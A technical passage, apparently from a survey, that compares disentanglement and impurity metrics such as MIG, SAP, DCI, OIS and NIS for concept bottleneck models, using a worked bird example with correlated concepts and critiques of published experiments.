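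MIG also depends on how the gap is normalized and whether activations are sampled. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides the gap by the total information that all the components carry about the factor, instead of by the factor's entropy. With this normalization, the faithful detector scores $0.722/1.278=0.565$. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), MIG was lower for randomly sampled activations than for their means because sampling adds noise. A hard CBM that samples binary values from its predicted probabilities would presumably score lower for the same reason.

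Chen and colleagues present MIG as suitable for vectors too, provided that one can estimate the mutual information, which is hard. If a unit outputs 16 numbers and each is divided into 20 bins, there are $20^{16}$ possible cells, or about $6.6\times10^{20}$, and nearly all of them will be empty in any dataset.

### Separated attribute predictability

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed a similar gap based on prediction. Their separated attribute predictability (SAP) score uses a table $S$ whose entry $S_{jk}$ measures how well component $j$ alone predicts factor $k$. For a numerical factor, the entry is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that a straight line explains. For a categorical one, it is the balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, after choosing the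 best threshold or thresholds. The score is the average gap between the two highest entries in each column:

$$\mathrm{SAP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(S_{j_k k}-\max_{j\neq j_k}S_{jk}\Big).$$

Kumar and colleagues wanted a score that matched what people see in the generated images when they vary one component. On a dataset of simple shapes, an older classifier-based score gave one of their models 98.7 and a competing autoencoder 95.7, although the competitor's images showed better separation. SAP reversed the order, giving their model 0.19 and the competitor 0.55.

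SAP computed from balanced accuracy never reaches 1 for balanced binary concepts, because even a useless unit scores 0.5. The faithful detector therefore gets $1-0.5=0.5$ with independent labels. In the bird example, the wrong unit predicts each concept with 80% accuracy, so SAP falls to 0.2. If SAP instead treats the labels as numbers and uses $R^2$, the same detector gets 1 with independent labels and $1-0.6^2=0.64$ with the correlated ones. SAP values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version.

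For the hidden-copy detector, the best single threshold on unit 1, which lies either between 0.00 and 0.05 or between 0.95 and 1.00, predicts concept 2 with 90% accuracy. The detector's SAP is therefore 0.1, half that of the faithful detector, even though one threshold recovers only part of the hidden information. Three thresholds would recover all of it and lower SAP to 0.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a component can capture several factors even when the SAP score is high. They suggest that this will often be because the factors are correlated, which can be checked using the true factor values. They leave sampling bias to future work, and they consider disentanglement less well defined when a correlation is natural, such as the rarity of beards on women.

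### DCI

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed training a model to predict each concept from all the units together, rather than testing each unit separately. They then build a matrix $R$, where $R_{ik}$ is the relative importance of unit $i$ for predicting concept $k$. This procedure yields three scores, known together as DCI.

- Disentanglement is high if each unit is important for only one concept. For unit $i$, let $P_{ik}=R_{ik}/\sum_{k'}R_{ik'}$ be the share of its importance that goes to concept $k$. The unit's score is $D_i=1+\sum_k P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}$, which is 1 if all its importance goes to one concept and 0 if the importance is spread evenly. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important units.
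- Completeness is the same calculation on the columns of $R$. It is high if each concept depends on only one unit.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the model predicts the concepts. As *DCI-ES* (2022) points out, this depends on whether the model is powerful enough to extract all the information in the representation.

The faithful detector can get perfect scores on all three DCI measures as long as the labels aren't identical, however strongly they are correlated. A decision tree predicting concept 1 will split on unit 1, because that removes all the uncertainty. Unit 2 also carries 0.278 bits about concept 1, but it adds nothing once the tree has used unit 1, so its importance is zero. Unlike MIG and SAP, which penalise what a unit reveals on its own, DCI counts only what the predictor uses. Some predictors would still use unit 2. A random forest, for example, usually considers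 only a random subset of the units at each split, so some trees may have to start with unit 2.

The same property lets the hidden-copy detector get a perfect score. Concept 1 can be recovered completely from its unit 2, but only by using several thresholds, so a tree that chooses the single best split will use unit 1 and stop. This probably explains why DCI barely distinguished pure from impure units when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built both kinds by hand.

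Correlated labels also lower DCI scores when the units make mistakes. Suppose each unit reports its own label but is wrong in a random 10% of images. Neither unit carries any information about the other concept beyond what its own label carries. But because unit 1 might be wrong, unit 2's report on the tail helps predict the wings. Splitting on unit 1 removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty about concept 1, and then splitting on unit 2 removes another 0.064. If importance is proportional to these reductions, unit 2 gets 11% of the importance for concept 1, and both disentanglement and completeness fall from 1 to 0.51.

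With independent labels, the same noisy units would still score 1, because unit 2 wouldn't help predict concept 1. So when concepts are correlated, a low DCI score may show only that the units are inaccurate. In this example, the tree's second split improves the predicted probabilities without changing any of the yes-or-no predictions.

DCI is even less reliable for the substitute detector. Its units are identical, so a tree could use either unit for either concept. Disentanglement is 0 if the tree uses unit 1 for both concepts, but 1 if it uses unit 1 for concept 1 and unit 2 for concept 2. Only informativeness would reliably show a problem, because the tree can predict concept 2 with just 80% accuracy.

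### Modularity and explicitness

Ridgeway and Mozer, also in 2018, proposed separate scores for modularity and explicitness. A component is perfectly modular if it has information about exactly one factor. If $m_{ik}$ is the mutual information between unit $i$ and concept $k$, and $\theta_i$ is the largest of these values for that unit, the unit's modularity is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq k_i}m_{ik}^2}{\theta_i^2\,(K-1)},$$

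where $k_i$ is the concept with the largest value. The overall score is the average over units. Because this formula looks along the rows of the table instead of the columns, it doesn't matter whether another unit carries the same information. Explicitness measures how well a simple classifier recovers the factors from all the components together. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe it as an average AUC from a linear classifier.

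In the bird example, each unit of the faithful detector has a modularity of $1-0.278^2=0.923$. Squaring makes the penalty for correlation mild. The substitute detector also scores 0.923, because each of its units is as specialised as a faithful one, even though they specialise in the same concept. Explicitness is lower for the substitute, at 0.90 compared with 1 for the faithful detector, because concept 2 can be recovered only with an AUC of 0.80.

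| Detector | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, independent labels | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful | 0.722 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.923 |
| Hidden-copy, two bins | 0.722 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.923 |
| Hidden-copy, fine bins | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Substitute | 0 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.923 |
| Biased | 0.521 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.853 |

SAP and DCI do not use bins, so their values for the hidden-copy detector are the same in both rows. The SAP value is based on a single threshold, and the DCI values are based on a decision tree, with importance measured by the entropy each split removes.

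When the labels are correlated, SAP is the only score in the table that ranks the faithful detector strictly above the other three whatever bins are used. MIG does so only if the bins are fine enough. However, the SAP values are so small that a few percentage points of estimation error could change the order. The biased detector scores lower mainly because it is inaccurate. Its unit 1 agrees with label 2 in 80% of images, exactly as often as label 1 does, so it carries no more information about tails than a faithful unit would.

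Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that modularity conflicts with correlated factors, because a unit that accurately encodes one factor inevitably carries information about the factors related to it. Compactness, also called completeness, has the reverse problem, because information about one factor inevitably appears in more than one unit.

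They tested the scores on artificial representations with four factors of five values each, varying how strongly the factors depended on one another and how much each component mixed them. When the factors were maximally dependent, MIG, SAP and modularity never reached their highest values, while the DCI disentanglement and completeness scores hardly changed with dependence. These results are consistent with the calculation for the two birds.

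MIG, SAP and the two DCI scores were below 1 even for independent factors and a perfect representation. This is expected for SAP, since guessing among five equally likely values gives 20% accuracy. The other scores would be 1 if calculated exactly, so estimation error presumably lowered them.

Almudévar and Ortega consider it a fault that DCI stays stable as the factors become more dependent. They argue that, for a given amount of mixing, the score should rise. If nearly all bananas are yellow, for example, a shape component that also encodes colour contains little information beyond shape. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to measure surplus information. It is less clearly right for a CBM, because someone may intervene on the unusual cases in which shape and colour don't match as expected.

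One way to avoid the dispute is to define modularity without reference to how often combinations occur. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, call a representation modular if each component is a function of its own factor alone. The faithful detector satisfies this definition however correlated the concepts are. The hidden-copy detector doesn't, because changing only the tail changes unit 1 from 0.95 to 1.00. But checking whether a detector satisfies the definition requires examples of the rare combinations. If no bird in the data had black wings and a pale tail, we couldn't tell what unit 1 would output for such a bird.

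### The cost of independent units

MIG and SAP give correlated units a lower score, but they don't require the units to be independent. Some training losses do require independence, which makes accurate units impossible if the labels are correlated.

Suppose two binary units are statistically independent and each is "on" in half of the images. They agree in 50% of images. The wing and tail labels agree in 80% of images, so in at least 30% of images the labels agree but the units don't. At least one unit must be wrong in each of those images, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%, and the average accuracy is at most 85%.

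A model can reach this limit by starting with the correct labels and getting one unit wrong in 30% of all images, half of them showing birds with both features and half showing birds with neither. If it splits the errors in each group equally between the two units, all four combinations occur 25% of the time and each unit is right in 85% of images.

If the labels agree with probability $a$, where $a$ is at least one half, the same argument gives a limit of

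$$1-\frac{a-0.5}{2}.$$

When the labels agree in 98% of images, the limit on concept accuracy is 76%. Letting the units be on more or less often than the labels helps only slightly. In the example with 80% agreement, the limit rises to about 87% at best, when each unit is on in about 63% of images. The same limit applies to soft units, because if two continuous activations are independent, their thresholded values are independent too.

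Such units also score poorly on MIG. Unit 1 of the 85% model carries 0.390 bits about concept 1 and unit 2 carries 0.066, so the gap is 0.324. This is less than half the faithful detector's score, so MIG, at least, doesn't score independent units higher than accurate ones here.

### What goes wrong even with independent concepts

Some failures of these scores, such as those caused by duplicated units, have nothing to do with correlated labels. If a representation contains two perfect copies of a wing detector and one perfect tail detector, the gap for wings is zero and MIG falls from 1 to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues note that SAP has the same weakness and suggest treating groups of correlated components as one.

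A standard CBM has one unit per concept, so exact copies should be rare unless the model has learned a substitute. But strongly correlated concepts produce near-copies even in a perfect model. When the wing and tail labels agree 98% of the time, the faithful detector's MIG is 0.141 and its SAP is 0.02. Grouping the units wouldn't help here, because the model is meant to keep wings and tails separate.

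Mahon and colleagues show that searching for the best component for each factor can also give misleading scores. In their example, one component predicts both the colour and the shape of an object with 75% accuracy, and another contains only noise. If the second component learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the representation gets closer to having one component for each factor, but MIG, SAP and DCI all fall. Mahon and colleagues instead assign all the factors at once and allow each component to represent only one. A CBM doesn't need this step because its designers have already assigned each unit to a concept.

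A more serious problem is information that no unit carries alone. For example, a model might be trained on three independent binary concepts and have a third unit that detects concept 3 perfectly. Units 1 and 2 detect their own concepts accurately but use the same four values as the hidden-copy detector, one pair for "absent" and one for "present". Unit 1 uses the higher value of a pair if the bird faces left, which half the birds do regardless of the three concepts. Unit 2 uses the higher value if either the bird faces left or concept 3 is present, but not both (the exclusive-or function).

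On its own, neither unit 1 nor unit 2 carries any information about concept 3, but together they determine it. Concept 3 is absent if both units take the higher value or both take the lower, and present if one takes the higher and the other the lower. MIG and modularity are both 1 for this model, however fine the bins, because they are computed from one unit at a time. DCI fits a predictor to all the units, but the predictor can predict concept 3 from unit 3 alone, so disentanglement is also 1.

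Mahon and colleagues propose a neuron knockout score to find such combinations. They train one neural network to predict a factor from all the components and another to predict it without the component assigned to that factor. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two networks. In the exclusive-or example, the network without unit 3 predicts concept 3 perfectly, so the score is 0. It would be 0.5 if all three units were faithful.

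Knockout doesn't solve the correlation problem, though. For the faithful detector in the bird example, a network without unit 1 can still predict wings from tails with 80% accuracy, so the score is $1-0.8=0.2$, the same as SAP. The other proposed score measures how accurately each component predicts its own factor, rescaled so that chance is 0. It gives the faithful detector a 1 even when labels are correlated, but it is essentially concept accuracy and doesn't measure what other information the unit contains.

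Whether hidden combinations matter in a CBM depends partly on the label predictor. Given only units 1 and 2, a nonlinear predictor can extract the exclusive-or, but a linear one cannot, because neither unit is correlated with concept 3.

### Orthogonal directions

A different group of scores looks at the directions that represent concepts inside a network. A concept activation vector is a direction in a hidden layer that points from the activations of images without the concept towards those of images with it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* measures entanglement by the cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The orthogonality of concept $i$ among $n$ concepts is

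$$O_i=1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\cos(w_i,w_j)\right|,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for concept $i$. The same paper adds a training loss that pushes the directions towards right angles. In experiments on CelebA and on synthetic birds whose beak and tail types were correlated, this made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 passes through the data, while the AUC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. The paper treats a cosine of zero as a sign of independence, which is a mistake if it refers to what the directions output.

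Suppose unit $i$ outputs $w_i^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector of features in the hidden layer. The covariance of two such outputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1^\top h,\;w_2^\top h)=w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This equals zero for every pair of orthogonal directions only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the first feature detects wings and the second detects tails, then $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$ are orthogonal, but their outputs have the same correlation of 0.6 as the labels.

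This is partly helpful for a CBM, because faithful detectors can have orthogonal directions however correlated the concepts are. But very impure units can have them too. For example, the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but their units output the sum and the difference of the wing and tail features, so each unit mixes both concepts.

The angle also depends on the scale of the features. If the network doubled the first feature and halved the weights on it, the sum and the difference would stay the same, but the cosine between the two directions would change from 0 to −0.6. Any score based on angles can therefore change even if the units' outputs stay the same.

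Orthogonality guarantees that moving the hidden activations along one concept's direction leaves the other concept's output unchanged. This is useful for steering, where someone adds a direction to the activations to change an image. With the original directions, adding a necktie might also add a moustache. But the guarantee covers only the linear outputs, and later layers may still respond to the change in other ways.

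### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, replaces a normalisation layer in the network with one that works in two steps. It first transforms the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then rotates them to align each axis with a concept. The first step makes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ the identity, so orthogonal axes always have uncorrelated outputs.

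With correlated concepts, this can make accurate units impure. Suppose the features are just the two correct labels, coded as $+1$ for present and $-1$ for absent. The closest uncorrelated outputs are $1.186c_1-0.395c_2$ for wings and $1.186c_2-0.395c_1$ for tails. The wing unit then takes four values.

| Bird | Output of the wing unit |
|---|---|
| Black wings, pale tail | 1.58 |
| Black wings, black tail | 0.79 |
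| Pale wings, pale tail | −0.79 |
| Pale wings, black tail | −1.58 |

The unit still detects wings with 100% accuracy with a threshold of zero. This doesn't contradict the 85% limit, because the two units are uncorrelated but not independent. However, the value of either unit now determines both concepts, so whitening has turned a faithful detector into one much like the hidden-copy detector.

Simple tests can miss information about the tail in the wing unit's output. Ranking the birds by that output to predict black tails gives an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the wing label. The unit therefore looks purer than the label, although a nonlinear probe of its output could reach 1.00.

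Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared several models using their own purity scores and found that concept whitening was at least as impure as methods trained without concept labels, even though whitening uses those labels and is explicitly designed to decorrelate its outputs. Forced decorrelation can't fully explain this result, because the methods ranked in the same order when the concepts were independent. Part of the impurity came from the size of the representation. Concept whitening produces a map of values for each concept, and using the full map gave more impurity than reducing it to a single number.

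## Oracle and niche impurity scores: comparing concept units with the labels themselves

MIG and SAP penalise the faithful detector because their ideal is a set of units that share no information. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed using the true labels as the standard instead. Their oracle impurity score (OIS) measures purity by this standard one unit at a time, and their niche impurity score (NIS) measures impurity from information spread over several units.

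### Building the oracle impurity score

The calculation uses one probe for each pair of a unit $i$ and a concept $j$, including the unit's own concept. Each probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. It is trained on 80% of the test images to predict the label of concept $j$ from the activation of unit $i$, and its AUC on the other 20% becomes entry $(i,j)$ of a matrix $\pi(\hat c,c)$. The diagonal entries show how well each unit predicts its own concept, and the off-diagonal entries show how well it predicts the other concepts.

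The next step is to compute the same matrix with the true labels in place of the activations, which gives $\pi(c,c)$. OIS is the scaled distance between the two matrices:

$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{K}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\big\rVert_F ,$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because the matrix has $K^2$ entries, OIS is simply twice the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of AUCs. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so no gap can exceed 0.5, and the factor of 2 makes the score run from 0 to 1.

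Subtracting the label matrix removes the independence assumption. When concepts are independent, one label predicts another with an AUC of 0.5, so anything above 0.5 counts as impurity. Mahinpei and colleagues had already used this comparison informally. When concepts are correlated, the baseline is higher. In the bird example it is 0.80, so a wing unit that predicts tails with an AUC of 0.80 adds nothing to the score. A model whose units equal the labels therefore scores 0 whatever the joint distribution of the concepts.

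Probes can also take vectors as input, so OIS works for concept embedding models, which MIG and SAP cannot handle in practice. OIS also uses the known pairing of units and concepts. If we swap the wing and tail units of a faithful detector, all four AUCs are off by 0.2 and OIS is 0.4.

### The four detectors

With probes that extract everything a unit contains, the bird example gives the following AUCs.

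| Detector | Unit 1, wings | Unit 1, tail | Unit 2, wings | Unit 2, tail | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | – |
| Faithful | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.283 |
| Substitute | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.283 |
| Biased | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.08 |

For the hidden-copy detector, two entries exceed the baseline by 0.2, so OIS is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}=0.283$. If the labels were independent, both entries would exceed a baseline of 0.5 by 0.5, and the same detector would score 0.707. Its units reveal both concepts completely in either case, but the score is lower with correlated labels because the wing label already predicts the tail fairly well, which raises the baseline and leaves less room to exceed it.

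The substitute detector also scores 0.283, but for a different reason. Its second unit predicts wings 0.2 better than it should and tails 0.2 worse. Squaring removes the signs, so missing information raises the score as much as surplus information does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they describe the score as covering undesired information that the units either encode or lack. But the two defects need different repairs, and the score alone does not show which one is present.

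The biased detector's score comes entirely from its diagonal. Its wing unit is right 92% of the time and agrees with the tail label in 80% of images, the same rate as the wing label. If the unit made the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly over all birds, it would agree with the tail label in only 75.2% of images, and OIS would rise to 0.093. The score would be worse even though the unit no longer failed mostly on the unusual birds. Two units that output random noise contain no information, yet they score 0.825, almost three times as much as the hidden-copy detector.

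Strong correlation makes the score even smaller. When wings and tails agree in 95% of images, the substitute detector's two errors are only 0.05 each and OIS is 0.07. The detector's tail unit still ignores tails completely and is wrong about every bird whose wings and tail differ, but these birds are too rare to affect an AUC much.

A large concept set dilutes the score in another way. Suppose one of 112 units predicted the wrong concept, and that concept's label agreed with the correct one in 80% of images. If every other entry in the matrix matched the corresponding entry for the labels, OIS would be about 0.005. A researcher looking for a particular bad unit would do better to examine the matrix than its norm.

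### Building the niche impurity score

OIS tests one unit at a time, so it cannot detect information that exists only in combinations of units. For example, the exclusive-or model has an OIS of 0, although its first two units together determine concept 3.

Training a probe for every subset of units would be impractical, since 112 units have more than $10^{33}$ subsets. NIS instead ranks the units for each concept by the absolute value of their correlation with its label. For a vector unit, it takes the largest correlation among the vector's entries. All units whose correlation exceeds a threshold $\beta$ form the concept's niche, and the score measures how well the units outside the niche predict the concept.

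For this step, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use one classifier that predicts all the concepts from all the units. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They hide the units inside the niche from the classifier and record the AUC it still reaches for the concept. They then average over concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which approximates

$$\mathrm{NIS}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AUC}_k(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

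Here $\mathrm{AUC}_k(\beta)$ is the AUC for concept $k$ with its niche hidden. A value near 0.5 is supposed to mean that units outside the niche carry no information about the concept, and a value of 1 that they carry all of it. In the exclusive-or example, the niche of concept 3 contains only unit 3, but the other two units still predict the concept perfectly, so its AUC is 1. With independent concepts, the remaining two AUCs are 0.5, so NIS is 0.67 instead of the 0.5 that three faithful units would give.

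This result assumes that the classifier can use whichever units remain visible. A classifier trained once on all the units might learn to predict concept 3 from unit 3 alone, without using the exclusive-or, and its accuracy on concept 3 would then fall to chance when unit 3 is hidden. Training a new classifier for each niche would be safer but slower.

### No label baseline

Unlike OIS, NIS doesn't subtract the score the labels themselves would get. For the faithful detector in the bird example, the tail unit has a correlation of 0.6 with the wing label. At thresholds below 0.6, both units are in the niche for wings and are hidden, so the AUC is 0.5. At higher thresholds, only the wing unit is hidden, and the tail unit predicts wings with an AUC of 0.80. The AUCs are the same for the tail label, so averaging over thresholds gives a perfect detector an NIS of $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.8=0.62$.

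| Detector | NIS, independent labels | NIS, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Hidden-copy | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Substitute | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Biased | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These values are for a classifier that makes the best use of the visible units. Correlation narrows the difference between the faithful and hidden-copy detectors from 0.47 to 0.06 and makes the substitute detector score better than the faithful one. Both of the substitute's units equal the wing label, so both are in the niche for wings at every threshold below 1, and no unit outside the niche can be used to predict wings. More generally, a unit that is visibly correlated with the wrong concept joins that concept's niche and is therefore left out of the score.

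A researcher could run the same procedure on the labels and subtract the result as a baseline, but would have to calculate it for each dataset because it doesn't rise steadily with correlation. For two balanced concepts, the baseline peaks at 0.625 when they agree in 75% of images and falls to 0.545 at 95%, where the second unit stays in the niche at almost every threshold. After subtraction, the faithful detector would score 0, but the substitute detector would score −0.06.

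### The hand-built test

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first tried both scores on representations whose impurity they knew. They drew 3,000 sets of five binary concepts from the signs of normal variables with a correlation of 0.25. For each concept, the pure representation outputs a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. The impure one divides each of those ranges into 16 narrow bands, and the band in which the output falls encodes the other four concepts.

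| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| SAP | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| MIG | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DCI disentanglement | 100.0% | 99.5% |

OIS and NIS clearly separate the two representations, while the older scores barely differ between them. The change in DCI is statistically significant but smaller than half a percentage point. MIG fails partly because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computed it with 20 bins, each 0.05 wide, so all 16 bands at either end fall into one bin.

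The missing baseline, the NIS of the labels themselves, can explain most of the pure representation's 66% on NIS. With a correlation of 0.25 between the normal variables, any two labels agree in about 58% of cases, and the best prediction of one label from the other four has an AUC of about 0.65. The labels themselves would therefore have an NIS of about 63%, and without this figure one can infer little about impurity from a score of 66%.

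However, the reported MIG of 99.9% and SAP of 48.7% look more like results for independent labels. With the stated correlation, a perfect representation should have a MIG of about 98% and a SAP of about 42%. If NIS also came from independent labels, the baseline would be near 50% and the 66% would need another explanation.

The impure results are also far below the OIS of about 75% and NIS of about 92% that perfect probes should give, since each impure unit determines all five concepts. An OIS of 22.6% suggests that the probes typically predicted the other concepts with an AUC of about 0.71 instead of 1. The bands are only about 0.003 wide, and a network with 32 hidden neurons has just 25 passes through the data to learn them.

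Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether the probe's size matters. On dSprites with independent concepts, OIS was nearly constant from 32 hidden neurons upwards and NIS from 16. This shows that the probe was large enough for the two CBMs they tested, whose impurities were presumably coarser than the artificial bands. A low OIS still means only that this kind of probe, with this much training, detected little impurity.

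### Experiments with trained models

They next tested whether the scores respond to known causes of impurity. Logit units generally scored worse than soft ones, and concept whitening's full maps scored worse than single numbers. However, NIS did not show the difference between soft and logit units on 3dshapes. They suggest that the task was complex enough to make both models spread information over all their units.

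They also shrank the networks in a CBM trained on TabularToy with independent concepts. As the concept encoder got smaller, OIS rose and concept accuracy fell. They interpreted this as a sign that small networks store other information in their units. That may be right, but inaccuracy alone raises OIS, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The coloured-background experiment used two identical CBMs trained on dSprites, again with independent concepts. One was trained on the original images, and the other on a version in which 75% of the images had a background shade specific to their class. The second model had higher task accuracy on its own validation images. On the original test images, it predicted the concepts about as accurately as the first model but did much worse at the task, even though the concepts fully determine the class.

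Concept accuracy did not reveal this problem, but OIS and NIS were both higher for the second model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that its units had encoded the background. The scores could detect this because each of the eight classes fixes the values of three of the five concepts, so a unit that encodes the class-specific shade also encodes other concepts. If the shade had been unrelated to all the labelled concepts, neither score could have detected it.

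The intervention experiment, also on dSprites, compared a soft CBM with a logit CBM of similar accuracy. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the soft model's task accuracy and sharply lowered the logit model's. The logit model also had the higher OIS and NIS, but corrections set soft and logit units to different kinds of value, so the method of correction, rather than impurity, could have caused the opposite effects on accuracy.

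To rule this out, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two logit CBMs with encoders of the same size but different label predictors, one with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and the other with layers of 8 and 4. Correcting concept values helped the model with the larger predictor and hurt the one with the smaller predictor, which again had the higher impurity scores. This removes the difference in encoder size but adds another confounder, because a very small label predictor might respond badly to corrected values regardless of what the concept units encode. Both experiments used independent concepts, so they don't show that the scores can identify unsafe interventions when concepts are correlated.

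### Is the score robust to correlation?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues claim that both scores are robust to correlated concepts. Their evidence is that several families of models, from CBMs to autoencoders trained without labels, ranked in the same order whether the concepts in a dataset were independent or strongly dependent.

A preserved ranking is useful for choosing between families of methods, but it is a weaker property than "robust" suggests, because the scores themselves can change a great deal. The hidden-copy detector ranks below the faithful one at any correlation short of perfect agreement, but its OIS falls from 0.707 to 0.283 and then to 0.07. Two models trained on data with different correlations therefore can't be compared by their scores. The families in the test also differed widely, whereas a developer is more likely to be choosing between two similar CBMs.

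In 2025, Parisini and colleagues compared three pairs of soft or logit CBMs with nearly identical accuracy but different amounts of leakage, which they judged by how much task accuracy fell after all the concepts were corrected. In the 3dshapes pair, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Repeated calculations of OIS on the same model varied so much that the confidence intervals didn't support a conclusion about which model leaked more.

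Part of this variation comes from the probes. Each calculation trains a new set and measures their AUCs on a fifth of the test images. In CUB that is roughly 1,200 photographs, of which only about 60 show an attribute found in ten of the 200 species. Averaging over the 12,544 AUCs in a full matrix for 112 concepts steadies the score, but OIS squares each gap before averaging, so random errors in both directions add up instead of cancelling.

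The same property is relevant to their other main objection, that OIS is well above zero for hard CBMs on every dataset they tried, with values comparable to those of the leaking models in the three pairs. They take this as proof of bias because they assume a hard CBM cannot leak, but the substitute detector is a counterexample. Ordinary mistakes also raise OIS, and estimation error would keep it above zero even for perfect units, as in the hand-built test, where the pure representation scored 4.7%. With about 600 test cases, a single AUC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.02, large enough to produce a score of that size. A reported OIS therefore needs a reference value, such as the result of running the full procedure on a second, independently split set of true labels.

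Parisini and colleagues also point out that OIS ignores leakage about the task. If the wing unit's spare decimal places encoded something that helps identify the species but is unrelated to any other labelled concept, OIS would stay at 0. They propose scores based on mutual information that cover both kinds of leakage, and they compared these with OIS across soft and logit CBMs on eight datasets. The correlation between OIS and the accuracy lost after interventions was 0.82 on 3dshapes with independent concepts, but −0.06 on HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the eight datasets. OIS is somewhat informative about interventions, at least on synthetic images, but unreliable on real ones.

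They judge NIS more harshly. After rescaling it so that 0 should mean no leakage, they found high values for hard CBMs on every dataset, as one would expect from a score with no label baseline. For the three pairs of models, they describe NIS as anticorrelated with both intervention performance and leakage. Leakier models do worse after interventions, so "performance" here presumably means the loss of accuracy. If so, the model that leaked more had the lower NIS. Three pairs are little evidence, but the substitute detector shows one way this could happen, since its misplaced unit enters the niche and is therefore excluded from the measurement.

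Neither score can show which part of an image a unit responds to, because both use the images unaltered. Raman and colleagues found failures of this kind that neither score had detected.

### Use in 2026

Both scores are still used despite the objections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses them as its direct measures of leakage. The paper adds a training penalty on the information that the concept units retain about the input, and reports that this penalty lowers OIS and NIS on CUB for most of the model types tested. For a soft, jointly trained CBM, OIS fell from 4.69% to 2.01% and NIS from 66.25% to 62.32%.

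The starting values in that comparison, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, need checking. They match the 2023 results for the hand-built pure representation in every digit, including the margins. That representation had five artificial concepts and no images, so a coincidence is very unlikely and a copying error seems more plausible. The comparison for intervention-aware concept embedding models, in which OIS fell from 8.74% to about 6.1%, doesn't depend on this row.

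Galliamov and colleagues also measured a hard, independently trained CBM without the penalty. It scored 3.77% on OIS and 65.15% on NIS, close to most of the soft models. When they removed the half of the concepts that mattered most for predicting the species, its OIS rose to 14.27%. They expected removing concepts to increase leakage, because training can then improve task predictions by encoding the missing information in the remaining units. But this model's encoder is trained without the task, and its units output only 0 or 1, so that explanation doesn't apply. The increase therefore suggests that OIS also depends on which concepts are in the set, which makes scores for the full and reduced sets hard to compare.

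Skirzyński and colleagues replace the single number with the two scores of Parisini and colleagues. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) keeps the probes and the label matrix but reports two values. The first is the average AUC for a unit's own concept. The second, which it calls the excess, is the average AUC for other concepts minus the same average for the labels.

In the bird example, these two figures distinguish detectors that OIS does not separate. The hidden-copy detector has an own-concept AUC of 1 and an excess of 0.20. The substitute's figures are 0.90 and 0.10, and the biased detector's are 0.96 and 0. Because the excess is signed, random errors can cancel, but a surplus in one pair of concepts can also cancel a deficit in another. Inaccurate units also lower the excess, so it is informative only alongside the own-concept AUC.

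*Certified, Not Explained* applies this comparison to an image model, dividing its features into one group per concept. Before the division, the excess over the labels was about −0.006, so the groups predicted one another's concepts about as well as the labels did. The division lowered cross-concept prediction below the label level. A later training method with mask supervision raised own-concept AUC by 0.017 but raised cross-concept AUC more, by 0.034. In the final models, the excess was 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.021). These models failed a test, set in advance, that required cross-concept prediction to stay below the label level.

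## Leakage as mutual information in excess of the labels

*Certified, Not Explained* measures the excess as a difference between AUCs and covers only the information that units carry about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues make a similar comparison in bits and extend it to the task label. Their first score measures how much more information a unit carries about the task label than its concept label does. Their second measures how much more information two units share than their concept labels do.

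### The two scores

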